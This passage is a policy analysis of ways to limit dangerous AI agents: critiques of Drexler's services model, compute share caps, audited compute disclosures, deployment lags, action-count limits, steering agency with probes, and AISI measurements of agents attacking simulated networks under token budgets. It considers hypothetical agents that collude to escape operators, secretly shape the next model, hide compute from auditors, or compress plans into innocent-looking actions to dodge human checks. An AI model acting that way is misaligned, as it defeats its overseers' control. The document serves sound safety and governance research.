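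A harder objection is that very capable AIs might predict one another's reasoning well enough to cooperate without communicating. Drexler answers that a system clever enough to infer that others like it exist would also infer that different ones exist, including judges and competitors, and would therefore see that deception is risky. That seems right as long as those different systems do exist, but systems with different goals aren't necessarily rivals. Two companies that sell unrelated products may join forces against a regulator, and two AIs with unrelated goals might both gain from escaping their operators' control.

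### Soares's objection and Drexler's reply

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticised the services idea in 2022 in an imagined conversation with Drexler, which he warned might misrepresent the real Drexler. Soares expects that dividing AI into services will either "fail to capture the heart of intelligence", leaving the services too weak to matter, or put so much general intelligence into one service that its makers face the full alignment problem, the difficulty of getting a very capable AI to pursue the aims they intend.

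Drexler replied that this confused the services model with the argument about collusion, which does not depend on the systems having limited intelligence. According to that argument, even superintelligent systems would find it difficult to collude under conditions that are natural to set up.

The reply answers the charge of weakness, because Drexler's services can be as intelligent as anyone likes. It doesn't remove the alignment problem inside a service, and Drexler doesn't claim it does. The 2025 essay allows for components that are individually untrustworthy and relies on the rest of the system to catch them. So the disagreement is about whether the checks would hold against a design service that understands pumps, critics and engineers better than any of the engineers do. If they would fail, Soares is right that dividing the work has only moved the problem.

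Soares also argues that even if divided systems are safe, somebody else may build an undivided one, and it may become dangerous before people and their services can respond. The reply does not address this timing problem. Drexler conceded in 2023 that language models might make general agents easier to build than expected, and that someone would probably build them. Drexler hopes that people will have used AI services to build strong defences by then.

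### Many services, one model

The 2019 report on comprehensive AI services (CAIS) appeared just before large general-purpose language models changed how developers build AI. Matthew Barnett's *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023) argues that Drexler missed the importance of foundation models, which are large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt cheaply to many tasks.

Barnett illustrates the economics with invented prices. If automating each task from scratch cost $1 trillion, companies would work through the economy slowly, starting with the most profitable tasks. If a general model cost $999 billion and each adaptation another $1 billion, automating the first task would still cost $1 trillion, but the next 99 would cost only $99 billion in total. Automating all 100 from scratch would cost $100 trillion. At these prices, companies would build almost every service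 on one of a few general models, and a fault in one model could spread to every service built on it.

This makes it harder to meet the condition that participants in a system should differ. Drexler replies that developers can make copies of a model differ through further training and instructions, and that a general model makes it easier to create specialists. Barnett also expects some specialisation to last, because a small translation model is cheaper to run than one that could manage a company. But a designer and a critic adapted from the same base model may miss the same flaw even without colluding. Models from separate developers would be better, though Barnett expects that only a few firms could afford to train the best ones.

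In the discussion that followed, one commenter argued that AI was already becoming more unified than in the future Drexler describes, with its many separate AIs. Copies of a model have the same memories and nearly the same values, so the commenter saw little that would divide them into factions. If such copies ever took control from people, they would be better described as one agent than as a society of services. Barnett replied that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, still behaved as a bounded service, and that nobody had seen its copies plot together. If a later model did take over, Barnett expected millions of copies to form a coalition.

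A coalition that never splits is hard to tell apart from a single agent. The commenter expected a model's values to come increasingly from its training and less from the instructions each copy receives, which would make a split less likely. This objection is more serious for a share cap than for Drexler, who can ask for different models, because a share cap by itself does not require them.

### Do valuable tasks come in small pieces?

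In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson treats the dispute over Drexler's report as a question about efficiency. A lumpy service covers a wide range of tasks that would be much more expensive to do separately. Hanson thinks Drexler and the critics agree that people can see and control the connections between services more easily than what happens inside them. They disagree about how large the lumps will be.

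Hanson compares AI services with companies. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to produce a few giant firms, but most industries did not develop that way. Economists explain the size of firms partly by the choice between making something and buying it. A company tends to make what it must coordinate closely with its main decisions, or what it can't easily describe in a contract, and to buy the rest. The maker of the infusion pump can order a battery from another company by specifying only its voltage, size and capacity. The motor and the software that controls it are harder to separate, because a change to one may require a change to the other.

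Hanson quotes several critics who expect AI work to favor single general systems over collections of separate services. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, points out that in image recognition and language, single networks trained on the whole task had overtaken systems built from separate parts. Shah expects services to come first, but he thinks a single general agent will beat them at most tasks once someone can build one. Drexler would divide the search for a cancer cure into smaller research goals that people can check. Peter McCluskey thinks this checking could delay a cure by hours or perhaps months compared with giving one agent the whole job, and finds the example "close enough to be unsettling".

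Hanson answers that even the best AI systems of the time had a great deal of internal structure and that larger ones would need more. The comparison with companies may not fully carry over, since company size is limited partly by the difficulty of managing many people, and copies of one model may be easier to manage. A few general models now do an enormous range of jobs, as Shah's argument would suggest. But companies often run them in teams under orchestrators, and Drexler counts the rise of such systems in favour of the services view.

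How much a cap would delay a job depends largely on the size of the pieces the job can be divided into. A job might need 5,000 chips for a day in a data centre where no process may use more than 1,000. If the job can't be divided, it takes five days, assuming it can run on 1,000 chips at all. If it can be divided into five processes, and coordinating them adds 20% to the work, it takes 1.2 days, but only if the cap counts each agent separately. Under a cap on process trees or causal graphs, the five would probably count as one process, and the divided job would take six days. Definitions that make it harder to spread one plan over many agents therefore also slow down ordinary teamwork between agents.

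### What Drexler's view and a cap disagree about

The case for a cap rests on the view that the compute behind a plan is the main source of danger. Drexler thinks the danger depends instead on whether the task has an end, what the system is allowed to do and who checks the result. He expects more capable systems to do better work in every role and wants safety tools to be as capable as the systems they protect.

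Suppose the engineers want to run a critic for one hour on 20,000 of the data centre's 100,000 chips, to check a pump that every hospital in the country will use. A 1% cap forbids this, though Drexler's principles allow it because the job ends after an hour and the critic can only report. Now suppose an agent runs indefinitely on only 500 chips, well within the cap, with internet access and instructions to make as much money as possible. Drexler gives a very similar system as an example of a dangerous one, because it could bet on a fall in share prices and then crash a power grid to make the bet pay off.

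## The case for limiting something else: research, deployment or autonomy

The critic on 20,000 chips and the money-making agent on 500 suggest that a process's size is a poor guide to its danger. Many safety proposals do not limit process size. Some limit the total compute a company may use to make its models more capable, however it divides that compute into jobs. Others restrict which models may do AI research, or how much an agent may do before a person steps in.

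The proposals to limit research aim mainly to slow AI development, which their supporters call pacing. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that no one knows what pacing would mean in practice, and warns that policymakers will turn to a flawed version if nobody works out a better one.

Slowing a whole company and restraining one agent are different aims, but a share cap would be less necessary if one rule did both. To compare such a rule with a cap, suppose a company with 100,000 chips gives a research agent 15,000 of them to help design the next model, and the agent secretly plans to make that model serve the agent's own aims. A 1% cap would limit the agent to 1,000 chips.

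### A public account of what compute is for

Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, offer the most detailed pacing plan. It starts with verified compute allocation disclosures, which are regular, audited statements of how a company uses its chips.

The company first logs every workload. Staff and AI classifiers then decide which workloads count as capabilities research. This covers running experiments on algorithms, producing and filtering training data, training more capable models, and using models internally in any way that supports these activities. Work that improves both safety and capabilities also counts. The company also estimates how many of its chips are idle.

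It then publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods and likely errors, and an outside auditor checks them. Larsen and Dean want false statements to carry penalties. They would begin with the safety frameworks that AI companies publish under SB 53, a California law, and move to financial disclosures or direct regulation as soon as possible.

The plan includes an invented disclosure and a second version in which the company has moved compute away from capabilities research:

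| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Some customer conversations also become training data. Larsen and Dean count the compute used for these conversations as capabilities work, which raises the totals to 66% before and 20% after.

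Each disclosure would also describe a sample of, say, 30 projects that the company classified as outside capabilities research, picked at random in proportion to their compute. If 10% of the compute for projects classified this way went to capabilities research, the sample would include at least one such project about 96% of the time. If only 2% did, the chance would be about 45%. Someone would still have to recognise from the description that the project was capabilities research.

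### From the log to a process tree

For research jobs, Larsen and Dean's log would contain the links between jobs needed to total the compute used across a process tree. Each entry would link to the agent that started the job and to any workloads and agents the job started. Entries for models used internally would link to the research jobs those models launched.

Suppose an agent uses 100 chip-hours in a day and launches two experiments, one of 9,000 chip-hours and one of 6,000. The smaller experiment starts another agent, which uses 100 chip-hours and launches a training run of 12,000. No single entry exceeds 0.5% of the 2.4 million chip-hours that 100,000 chips provide in a day. Adding up the entries linked by pointers gives 27,200 chip-hours, or 1.13%, which would break a 1% daily cap on process trees.

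Larsen and Dean don't propose such a cap, and their log would not cover every tree of jobs (an agent and the helpers it starts). An entry for a customer's agent records the account, the model and the number of tokens, but doesn't link to other jobs. If that agent started fifty helpers, the company could add up the account's total use but might not be able to separate the helpers from the customer's other work. Transcripts could help, but the company has agreed not to keep them for some customers. The log also only records jobs, so stopping one in progress would require separate controls in the software or the chips.

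### Deciding what counts, and catching mistakes

A limit on capabilities research needs a definition that companies can't easily work around. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want one that slows AI progress even if companies relabel their work, and that reasonable experts would mostly apply in the same way. Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities research would meet both criteria, but they prefer a narrower definition because it leaves compute for safety research and allows outside access to models, which spreads both power and information about what the models can do.

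Since the boundary is fuzzy, they would rather count a harmless activity as capabilities research than miss one that speeds up progress. They would consider dropping the exceptions for narrow safety work and product development if those proved too hard to judge.

They also treat activities that need little computation as negligible. That makes sense for slowing research, since a job on ten chips will rarely speed up research much at a company with 100,000, but it would work poorly for catching dangerous agents, because small jobs can also do serious harm.

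In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) says the auditor must confirm both that the company uses its visible compute as it claims and that it has no hidden compute. Larsen and Dean list seven kinds of attack on the disclosures. They worry particularly about mislabelled research and compute outside the company, because both can arise without anyone lying.

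They argue that their basic steps would fail against a company determined to cheat, but that additional measures could keep the error to about 6%. This figure is an estimate for a kind of audit that companies have not yet set up. The 6% has to cover both halves of the auditor's job, so it might be, say, 2% hidden compute and 4% misclassified compute.

If the 6% is a share of all the company's compute, a company that reports using 15% for capabilities research might really be using 21%, 40% more than a 15% cap allows. That gap may be tolerable for a limit on research as a whole, but it would be far too large for a 1% cap on each process, since 6% of the chips could run six processes at the limit without the auditor's knowledge.

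### What a 15% cap might achieve

The other half of the plan is to reduce the share of computing power spent on capabilities research. In the blog version, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in the intelligence explosion, by which they mean a period of very fast progress in which AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more durable policy in place, such as an international agreement. They say they are not very confident in any particular detail of the plan.

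Any estimate of the delay depends on how much the speed of research falls when its compute does. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

software progress ∝ *L*^0.55 × *R*^0.45

where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *R* is research compute. Starting from the example disclosure, a cut from 66% to 15% divides research compute by 4.4. If labour stays the same, progress slows by a factor of 4.4^0.45, or about 1.95. Work that would have taken a year takes a little under two, for a delay of about eleven months.

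That is close to Larsen and Dean's figure, but the agreement depends on the assumptions. If the work would have taken two years, the delay would be almost two years. If AI agents do nearly all the research and the cap also divides their compute by 4.4, labour falls too, and progress in this formula slows by the full factor of 4.4, so a year's work would take more than four years.

The formula is also relevant to a dispute about what has been speeding up AI research. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the past year and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli replies that a company whose researchers produce ideas faster has a strong reason to buy more compute to test them. After allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's contribution below 50% and concludes that the evidence favours limits on research compute. If METR's figure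 is nearer the truth, limiting the models that do the research looks more attractive.

Like any share cap, this one allows more compute as the company grows. If the company's total compute doubled every year, 15% of the new total would match 66% of the old one after a little over two years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. In the model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the time horizon. A single cut in the research share lowers the amount of compute without changing how fast it grows afterwards, so it mostly delays progress. The model assumes that better algorithms require more compute for experiments, which rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

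Where the freed compute goes also matters. Larsen and Dean's example gives most of it to customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* uses an economic model to examine the opposite shift, from customers to safety research. In the model's baseline case, making this shift early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. The best rule tested that also cut capabilities research gave results within one percentage point of these. Slowing capabilities research gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate, but it also prolongs exposure to the risks at each level of capability. The percentages depend heavily on assumed inputs, such as how quickly safety research reduces danger, so they are weak evidence against a cap.

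None of this would stop the agent with the secret plan. Its 15,000 chips are exactly 15% of the company's compute, so the company could keep running it under the cap by giving up all its other capabilities research. A dangerous agent working for a customer would not count towards the cap unless its output fed into training or capabilities research. The delay might help indirectly by giving people longer to learn how to detect such a plan.

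### Restricting which models do the research

A deployment lag keeps a company's newest models out of its own AI research. elifland and romeo define an *X*-month lag as allowing only models that are at least *X* months old, or no more capable than the company's models were *X* months ago. A freeze bars models above a fixed capability level from AI research.

Lifland and colleagues suggest a lag of perhaps nine months, so a model that finished training in January could start helping with research in October. They expect this to slow progress and to postpone the time when AI systems can sabotage research or shape the next model to their own aims, as the agent in the example is trying to do. The company would have to give those 15,000 chips to an older and probably weaker model, and its staff would have had nine months to study that model's behaviour.

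A much shorter wait could be used mainly for testing. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies the exact weights of a saved version of the model. For at least ten days afterwards, the company could use that version only for safety tests. The wait might later rise to 90 days, partly because problems with swarms, long tasks and memory take longer to show up. An auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency, for example to respond to another model already causing harm.

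annawang would let training continue during the wait, because banning it would discourage developers from submitting versions for testing and would let improvements in algorithms pile up. Lifland calls such a build-up a software overhang. If better software tripled what each chip could achieve during a year in which regulators allowed no large training runs, the first run afterward would benefit from the whole improvement at once. Other countries might also steal the software before then.

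Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, would rather slow AI by blocking internal deployment than by moving compute to other uses. According to elifland and romeo, Hubinger mostly discusses this as part of a system based on risk assessments, while they compare the policies in isolation. They consider a compute cap about as good as a lag or freeze, or slightly better, though they say they may well change their minds. Ideally, they would combine the cap with a lag, because the cap slows research immediately and the lag has longer-term benefits, but they would support either one if it were the only politically feasible option.

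Regulators could also limit assessed risk directly. Lifland and colleagues propose that outside assessors enforce a maximum, such as a 1% risk per month of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. A constant monthly risk of 1% adds up to about 11% over a year, so the limit is less strict than it sounds. But it could apply directly to a large agent running on permitted compute, because an assessor could refuse to approve the agent until the company explained how it would detect a secret plan. Lifland and colleagues consider this approach ideal if regulators can carry it out well, but worry that its subjectivity would make it easier for a malicious or incompetent government to misuse.

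A lag still requires compute records. Lifland points out that an auditor must check that no internal workload runs a restricted model, which means accounting for all the compute. The auditor must also check that the company isn't bringing in research done by newer models that it sells to the public. Even with perfect records, a lag limits which model runs but not how many chips it uses, so an old model that has hidden its aims for nine months could still use all 15,000 chips.

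### Counting actions instead of compute

Osogami would limit how long an agent acts without a person. The effect of extra inference compute varies with the task, the model and the way it searches for an answer, and researchers have studied only a few of the possible search methods. An agent might also find a good series of steps through a long search, then train its language model to produce the whole series directly. Its next attempt would take little computation, though the agent would be no less capable.

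Osogami's rule starts from actions that are each safe in normal circumstances. An agent may take up to *T* of them in a row if there is enough evidence that all sequences of *T* − 1 actions carry very low risk. Once it reaches the limit, it must consult a person before continuing. Regulators can raise the limit to *T* + 1 only when they have the same evidence for sequences of *T* actions.

To get permission, a developer would tell the regulator which actions the agent can take, how many it can take alone, and what evidence shows that shorter sequences are safe. That evidence would be difficult to gather because an agent with 100 possible actions has 10²⁰ possible sequences of ten, and tests can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Osogami relies on long experience without serious trouble, which may miss a rare but disastrous sequence. He presents the rule as a baseline for further research.

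If the agent planning to corrupt the next model were limited to 50 actions at a time, a person would check on it after every 50. That would help if tampering took thousands of actions and the person noticed something strange. But Osogami suggests that developers may count only actions with effects outside the agent, such as calls to other software, and leave out its internal reasoning. The agent could then use its 15,000 chips to think for a month and compress the plan into a few innocent-looking actions. A share cap, by contrast, would limit the thinking but allow any number of actions.

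Osogami extends the rule to groups of agents by counting all their connected actions together. A central controller can keep the count for the agents it manages, but agents without one would have to report their actions to one another. Osogami has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance, and such agents are also a problem for any definition of a process.

The limit could be built into the agent's goals, so that the agent keeps the count itself and shuts down when it reaches the limit. But an agent with secret aims might not cooperate, so it would be better to have software outside the model keep the count.

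### Turning down an agent's agency

Two agents may take the same number of actions and still differ in how hard they are to redirect. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, would measure this directly, along three dimensions:

- preference rigidity, or how consistently the agent keeps its preferences from one task to another
- independent operation, or how far it proceeds on its own assumptions without asking a person
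- goal persistence, or how hard it keeps pursuing a goal after its first attempts fail

Boddy and Joseph see agency as separate from intelligence. A highly capable model could therefore be set to low agency for sensitive work, and a weaker one could still be dangerously stubborn. Common tests of agents mix the two, because an agent may complete a long task through skill, persistence or both. Boddy and Joseph don't reject compute limits, and they compare their proposed ceilings on agency to treaties that would cap training compute.

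They would measure each dimension with a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates a property from the numbers inside a running model. A second probe would supply a direction in which to push those numbers. If *h* is the list of numbers at one layer of the model and *v* is the direction for, say, persistence, the software replaces *h* with

*h* + *αv*

and adjusts *α* until the measured persistence reaches the chosen setting. Earlier researchers used this method to read and change a chatbot's impression of its user's age, gender, education and social class. Boddy and Joseph hope it will work for agency too, but they have not tested it. A user's age is a fairly simple thing to represent, while persistence may appear only over hundreds of steps and differ between tasks.

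Turning down an agent's persistence, if it worked, might stop a secret plan that a compute limit couldn't, because the agent might abandon the plan at the first obstacle, however many chips it had. Boddy and Joseph argue that reading a model's internal state is harder to fool than watching its output. But lower persistence could also make the agent give up on difficult research, and they suggest keeping persistence high for critical infrastructure, where reliability matters.

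Swarms are harder to assess because the probes measure one model at a time, while a group's persistence may come from the program that runs it. A simple program could give each agent one small step, replace any agent that stopped, and continue until the job was done. The group would pursue its goal for months even though every agent scored low on the probes.

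## Does a smaller compute budget make one agent less dangerous?

A cap on single agents improves safety only if an agent with less compute is less able to carry out a harmful plan. Bengio and colleagues argued that it is, based on general reasoning about capabilities. Researchers can now measure this effect for cyberattacks by giving an agent a simulated network to attack and a token budget, then recording how far it gets before the tokens run out.

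### Ten times the tokens

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran such an experiment on seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports the results for two simulated test networks, called cyber ranges. An attack takes 32 steps on the first, a company network, and 7 on the second, an industrial control system.

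Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the operator needed no special skill to get this gain. Progress grew with the logarithm of the budget, so each tenfold increase added roughly the same number of steps. The researchers saw no sign of a plateau.

Newer models made a bigger difference. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps, while Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. The best single run completed 22 steps, which would take a human expert about 6 of the estimated 14 hours for the whole attack. On the industrial control system, the newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run got past the third step.

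If the 59% gain applies to Opus 4.6, its average with 100 million tokens was about 15.6 steps. A straight line through its two results gives

steps = 9.8 + 5.8 × log₁₀(tokens / 10 million)

On this line, the agent completes about 1.7 fewer steps each time its budget is halved. Cutthe budget by 90%, from 100 million tokens to 10 million, and the agent loses a little over a third of its progress. A smaller budget makes the agent less capable, but its progress falls by a much smaller percentage than its budget.

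### The first complete runs

An average number of steps can understate what a cap does, because some attacks cause most of their harm only when the attacker finishes. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the 32-step range. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the model completed the 32-step range in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial range in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step range in 3 of 10 attempts.

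In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished the 32-step range with less than 30 million tokens. A strict budget of 10 million tokens would therefore have stopped the best agents from completing the attack, though they would still have got a long way into the network. This is probably the best evidence that a cap on a single agent can work.

AISI's newest results come from a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168 of computation, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run cost about $50.

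The test favoured the models because AISI disabled their cyber safeguards and no security team was trying to stop them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave them more initial access than AISI intended. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, so its failures don't show that it would fail at every budget.

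### How much of a data centre this takes

A run of 100 million tokens uses a tiny fraction of a large data centre's capacity. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B performs about 8 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so the run takes about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second could do this in a day at full speed, or in about ten days at a cautiously assumed 10% of full speed.

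In the earlier 100,000-chip data centre, a 1% cap allows an agent 1,000 chips, which is enough for about 10 billion tokens a day, or a hundred attempts of 100 million tokens each. To stop an agent from using 30 million tokens in one day, the cap would have to be about three chips, or 0.003%. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their newest models. A larger model would need more chips for the same number of tokens, but it would have to be hundreds of times larger before a 1% cap blocked a one-day run of 30 million tokens.

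AISI's studies are therefore evidence about much stricter limits than the 1% used in the earlier examples. An operator could impose such limits as token budgets, but budgets that small would also stop much ordinary work.

### Which tasks need the tokens

AISI's wider budget study covered software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and health care as well as cyberattacks. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software tasks by about 25%. A budget of up to 5 million tokens improved results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, by about 22%. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's set of smaller cyber tasks went unsolved until the budget reached 10 million tokens or more.

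An agent also needs more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. AISI compared the two on 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, using the successful run with the fewest tokens for each. An agent uses thousands of tokens on work that a person could do in a minute, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's. The results varied a lot around this trend, and AISI has not tested it outside software and cyber tasks. Still, the trend supports the idea that large plans need a lot of compute, at least when they would also take people a long time.

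A small budget rules out the longest tasks first. At the time of the study, the best models had an 80% chance of completing cyber tasks that take an expert about 2 hours when given 2.5 million tokens. With 50 million tokens, that task length rose to about 14 hours. For one somewhat weaker model, the same increase in tokens raised it from 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The proportional gains were similar, but the best models gained about 12 hours and the weaker one a little over 3.

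Extra tokens did not help on every test. On HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, and helps little when feedback is weak or missing. A model can reread its medical answer, but it gets no feedback on whether the patient recovered.

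This makes it harder to extend the cyber results to other dangerous plans. Deceiving people, for instance, may bring slow and ambiguous feedback, so beyond some point extra compute might add little to an agent's skill at it. A cap above that point would then leave the agent just as good at deception and limit only how many people it could deceive at once.

Older models made little use of large token budgets in cyber tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security firm Irregular, reports that many lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly raised the cost. That began to change with the models of November 2025. For newer models, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points.

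### A plateau and an exchange rate

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) found plateaus much more widely. Then a fellow with the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he wanted to know whether heavy use of inference would undermine limits on training. He compared public results on four tests, including Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam. In every period he studied, scores stopped rising once models used more than a certain number of tokens.

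The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. AISI also found diminishing returns, because when progress follows the logarithm of the budget, each further step takes more tokens than the last. It did not find a point where the gains stop, but its cyber-range study went no further than 100 million tokens, and there may be a plateau beyond that.

The tasks were also very different. A model answering an exam question gets no new information while it thinks, and more thinking may not change its answer once it has settled on one, whereas an agent in a cyber range gets a response to everything it tries. The token budgets differed too. One of the larger counts in Ruiloba Portilla's analysis is 1.6 million tokens for all 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, or at most about 8,000 per question. AISI allowed more than 10,000 times that number for one attempt at its range.

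Ruiloba Portilla also compared different models, averaging the ten best scores at each level of token use, while AISI followed the same model as its budget grew. A model that uses unusually many tokens on an exam may be struggling with it, which would lower the scores at the high end of token use. His data were sparse, and he did not study repeated attempts, which can keep raising the chance of at least one success. AISI's result on HealthBench fits his findings, so plateaus probably depend on the kind of task.

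The same analysis estimates how much extra inference can make up for less training. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with ten times as much needed 111,300. These token counts differ by a factor of about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, although Ruiloba Portilla describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25. Both figures fall within the one to two orders of magnitude that earlier researchers had estimated.

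The saving in tokens is also larger than the saving in computation, because the model with less training is usually smaller and needs less computation per token. If developers split a tenfold increase in training compute equally between a larger model and more data, the smaller model has about a third as many weights as the larger one. Generating 14 times as many tokens with the smaller model then takes only about 4.5 times as much computation.

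Better training can therefore make up for a cap on a running agent's compute. If an operator cut an agent's tokens by a factor of 14, the developer could restore the agent's score on this exam by training the next model with ten times the compute. How well this works depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models and found that the larger gained about five times as much from each additional token on a hard scientific programming test, while the smaller gained more on a test of tool use in conversations.

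### How quickly a fixed budget loosens

As models improve, they need fewer tokens for the same work, so a budget that once stopped an agent eventually lets it through. AISI's results for the 32-step range allow a rough estimate of how quickly this happens. GPT-4o needed 10 million tokens to complete an average of 1.7 steps. On the straight line for Opus 4.6, the same progress takes

10 million × 10^((1.7 − 9.8) / 5.8) ≈ 400,000 tokens

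That is 25 times fewer after 18 months, or about 8.5 times fewer each year. The estimate extends the line well below the budgets the line is based on, and it depends heavily on the slope. If Opus 4.6 had gained 40% from the larger budget instead of 59%, the line would be flatter and the reduction would be more than a hundredfold.

The length of the tasks that models can complete gives a second estimate. AISI found in February 2026 that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months with a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens. Raising the budget 20-fold, to 50 million tokens, makes the tasks they can complete about seven times longer. At that rate of doubling, models take about 13 months to improve as much without extra tokens. A year of progress therefore has about the same effect as a 15-fold increase in the budget.

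These estimates count tokens, and newer models may use more compute per token. Prices offer a partial check. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) reports that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games falls by a factor of about 13 each year. Part of this drop comes from cheaper chips, which do not reduce the amount of computation a task needs.

Zhu (2026) found in *The Price of Intelligence* that the price customers pay for each completed task has stopped falling, because reasoning models use so many more tokens. Roodman measured the lowest price of reaching a fixed score, while Zhu's figure also reflects customers now choosing more expensive models. Roodman's measure matters more for a cap, since an agent short of compute could use a model that needs less of it.

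### A fixed share of a growing total

A share cap also loosens as the total grows. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates from chip sales that the world's capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity in 8-bit arithmetic rose only 2.6-fold. The two differ because agents also depend on memory and on the connections between chips. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) includes both in the measure. A 1% share measured in FLOP would have grown 2.6-fold over that year, but the agents running on it could have done 4.6 times as much work.

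An individual data centre may grow more slowly or not at all. If the capped system grows as fast as the world total, the two effects multiply. With the first estimate, the cap becomes about 39 times looser in a year (8.5 × 4.6). The table shows how long a cap takes to become ten times looser, at which point an agent can complete a task that once needed ten times its allowance.

| Estimate | Absolute cap | Share cap, if the total also grows |
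|---|---|---|
| Steps in the cyber range | 13 months | 7.5 months |
| Length of cyber tasks | 10 months | 6.5 months |

If recent progress continues at the same speed, the operator would have to lower a 1% cap to about 0.026% after a year and below 0.001% after two to keep it as strict as it was at the start. An absolute cap would also have to be lowered, but by less.

Even a small share of the world's computing power is a large amount. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the hardware produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's best models. One per cent of that hardware could run hundreds of thousands of agents, and perhaps millions.

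### Harm within a small budget

Some harmful tasks already need so little compute that no practical cap would stop them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in a controlled test by the research group Epoch AI, the openly available model GLM 5.3 produced working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. In AISI's study with Irregular, attempts limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

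AISI gave the improved Mythos Preview 2.5 million tokens, which AISI considers a low budget, for each of six cyber tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours. The model solved all six on every attempt. These tasks were separate from the 32-step range and in some ways easier. But a cap of 2.5 million tokens, one fortieth of the largest budget in the range study, would not have stopped the model from solving tasks like these.

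Success in a test does not always lead to harm. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved in a test on real software and hardware. Polls of US adults from June and September 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced cyber incidents. But three months is a short time, and such polls might miss a rise in attacks on companies.

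### What a cap stops and what it slows

If a cap limits only how many chips an agent can use at once, the agent can still finish by working longer. A GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's hardest range typically takes 15.4 hours, and at a tenth of the speed it would take a little over six days. That might give a security team time to notice the attack, but AISI's range had no such team, so its results don't measure how much the delay would help.

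A limit on total tokens can stop the attack altogether, unless another agent continues it with a new budget. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a case in which one AI model built on another's earlier progress, saving time and money. Stopping an agent does not undo what it has done, so its operator has to deal with that before starting another.

Repeated attempts can also make a limit on each attempt less effective. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 25 succeeds is 72%. But if a task needs 30 million tokens in one continuous run, every attempt limited to 10 million will fail. The limit therefore works best against tasks that an agent cannot divide up or resume.

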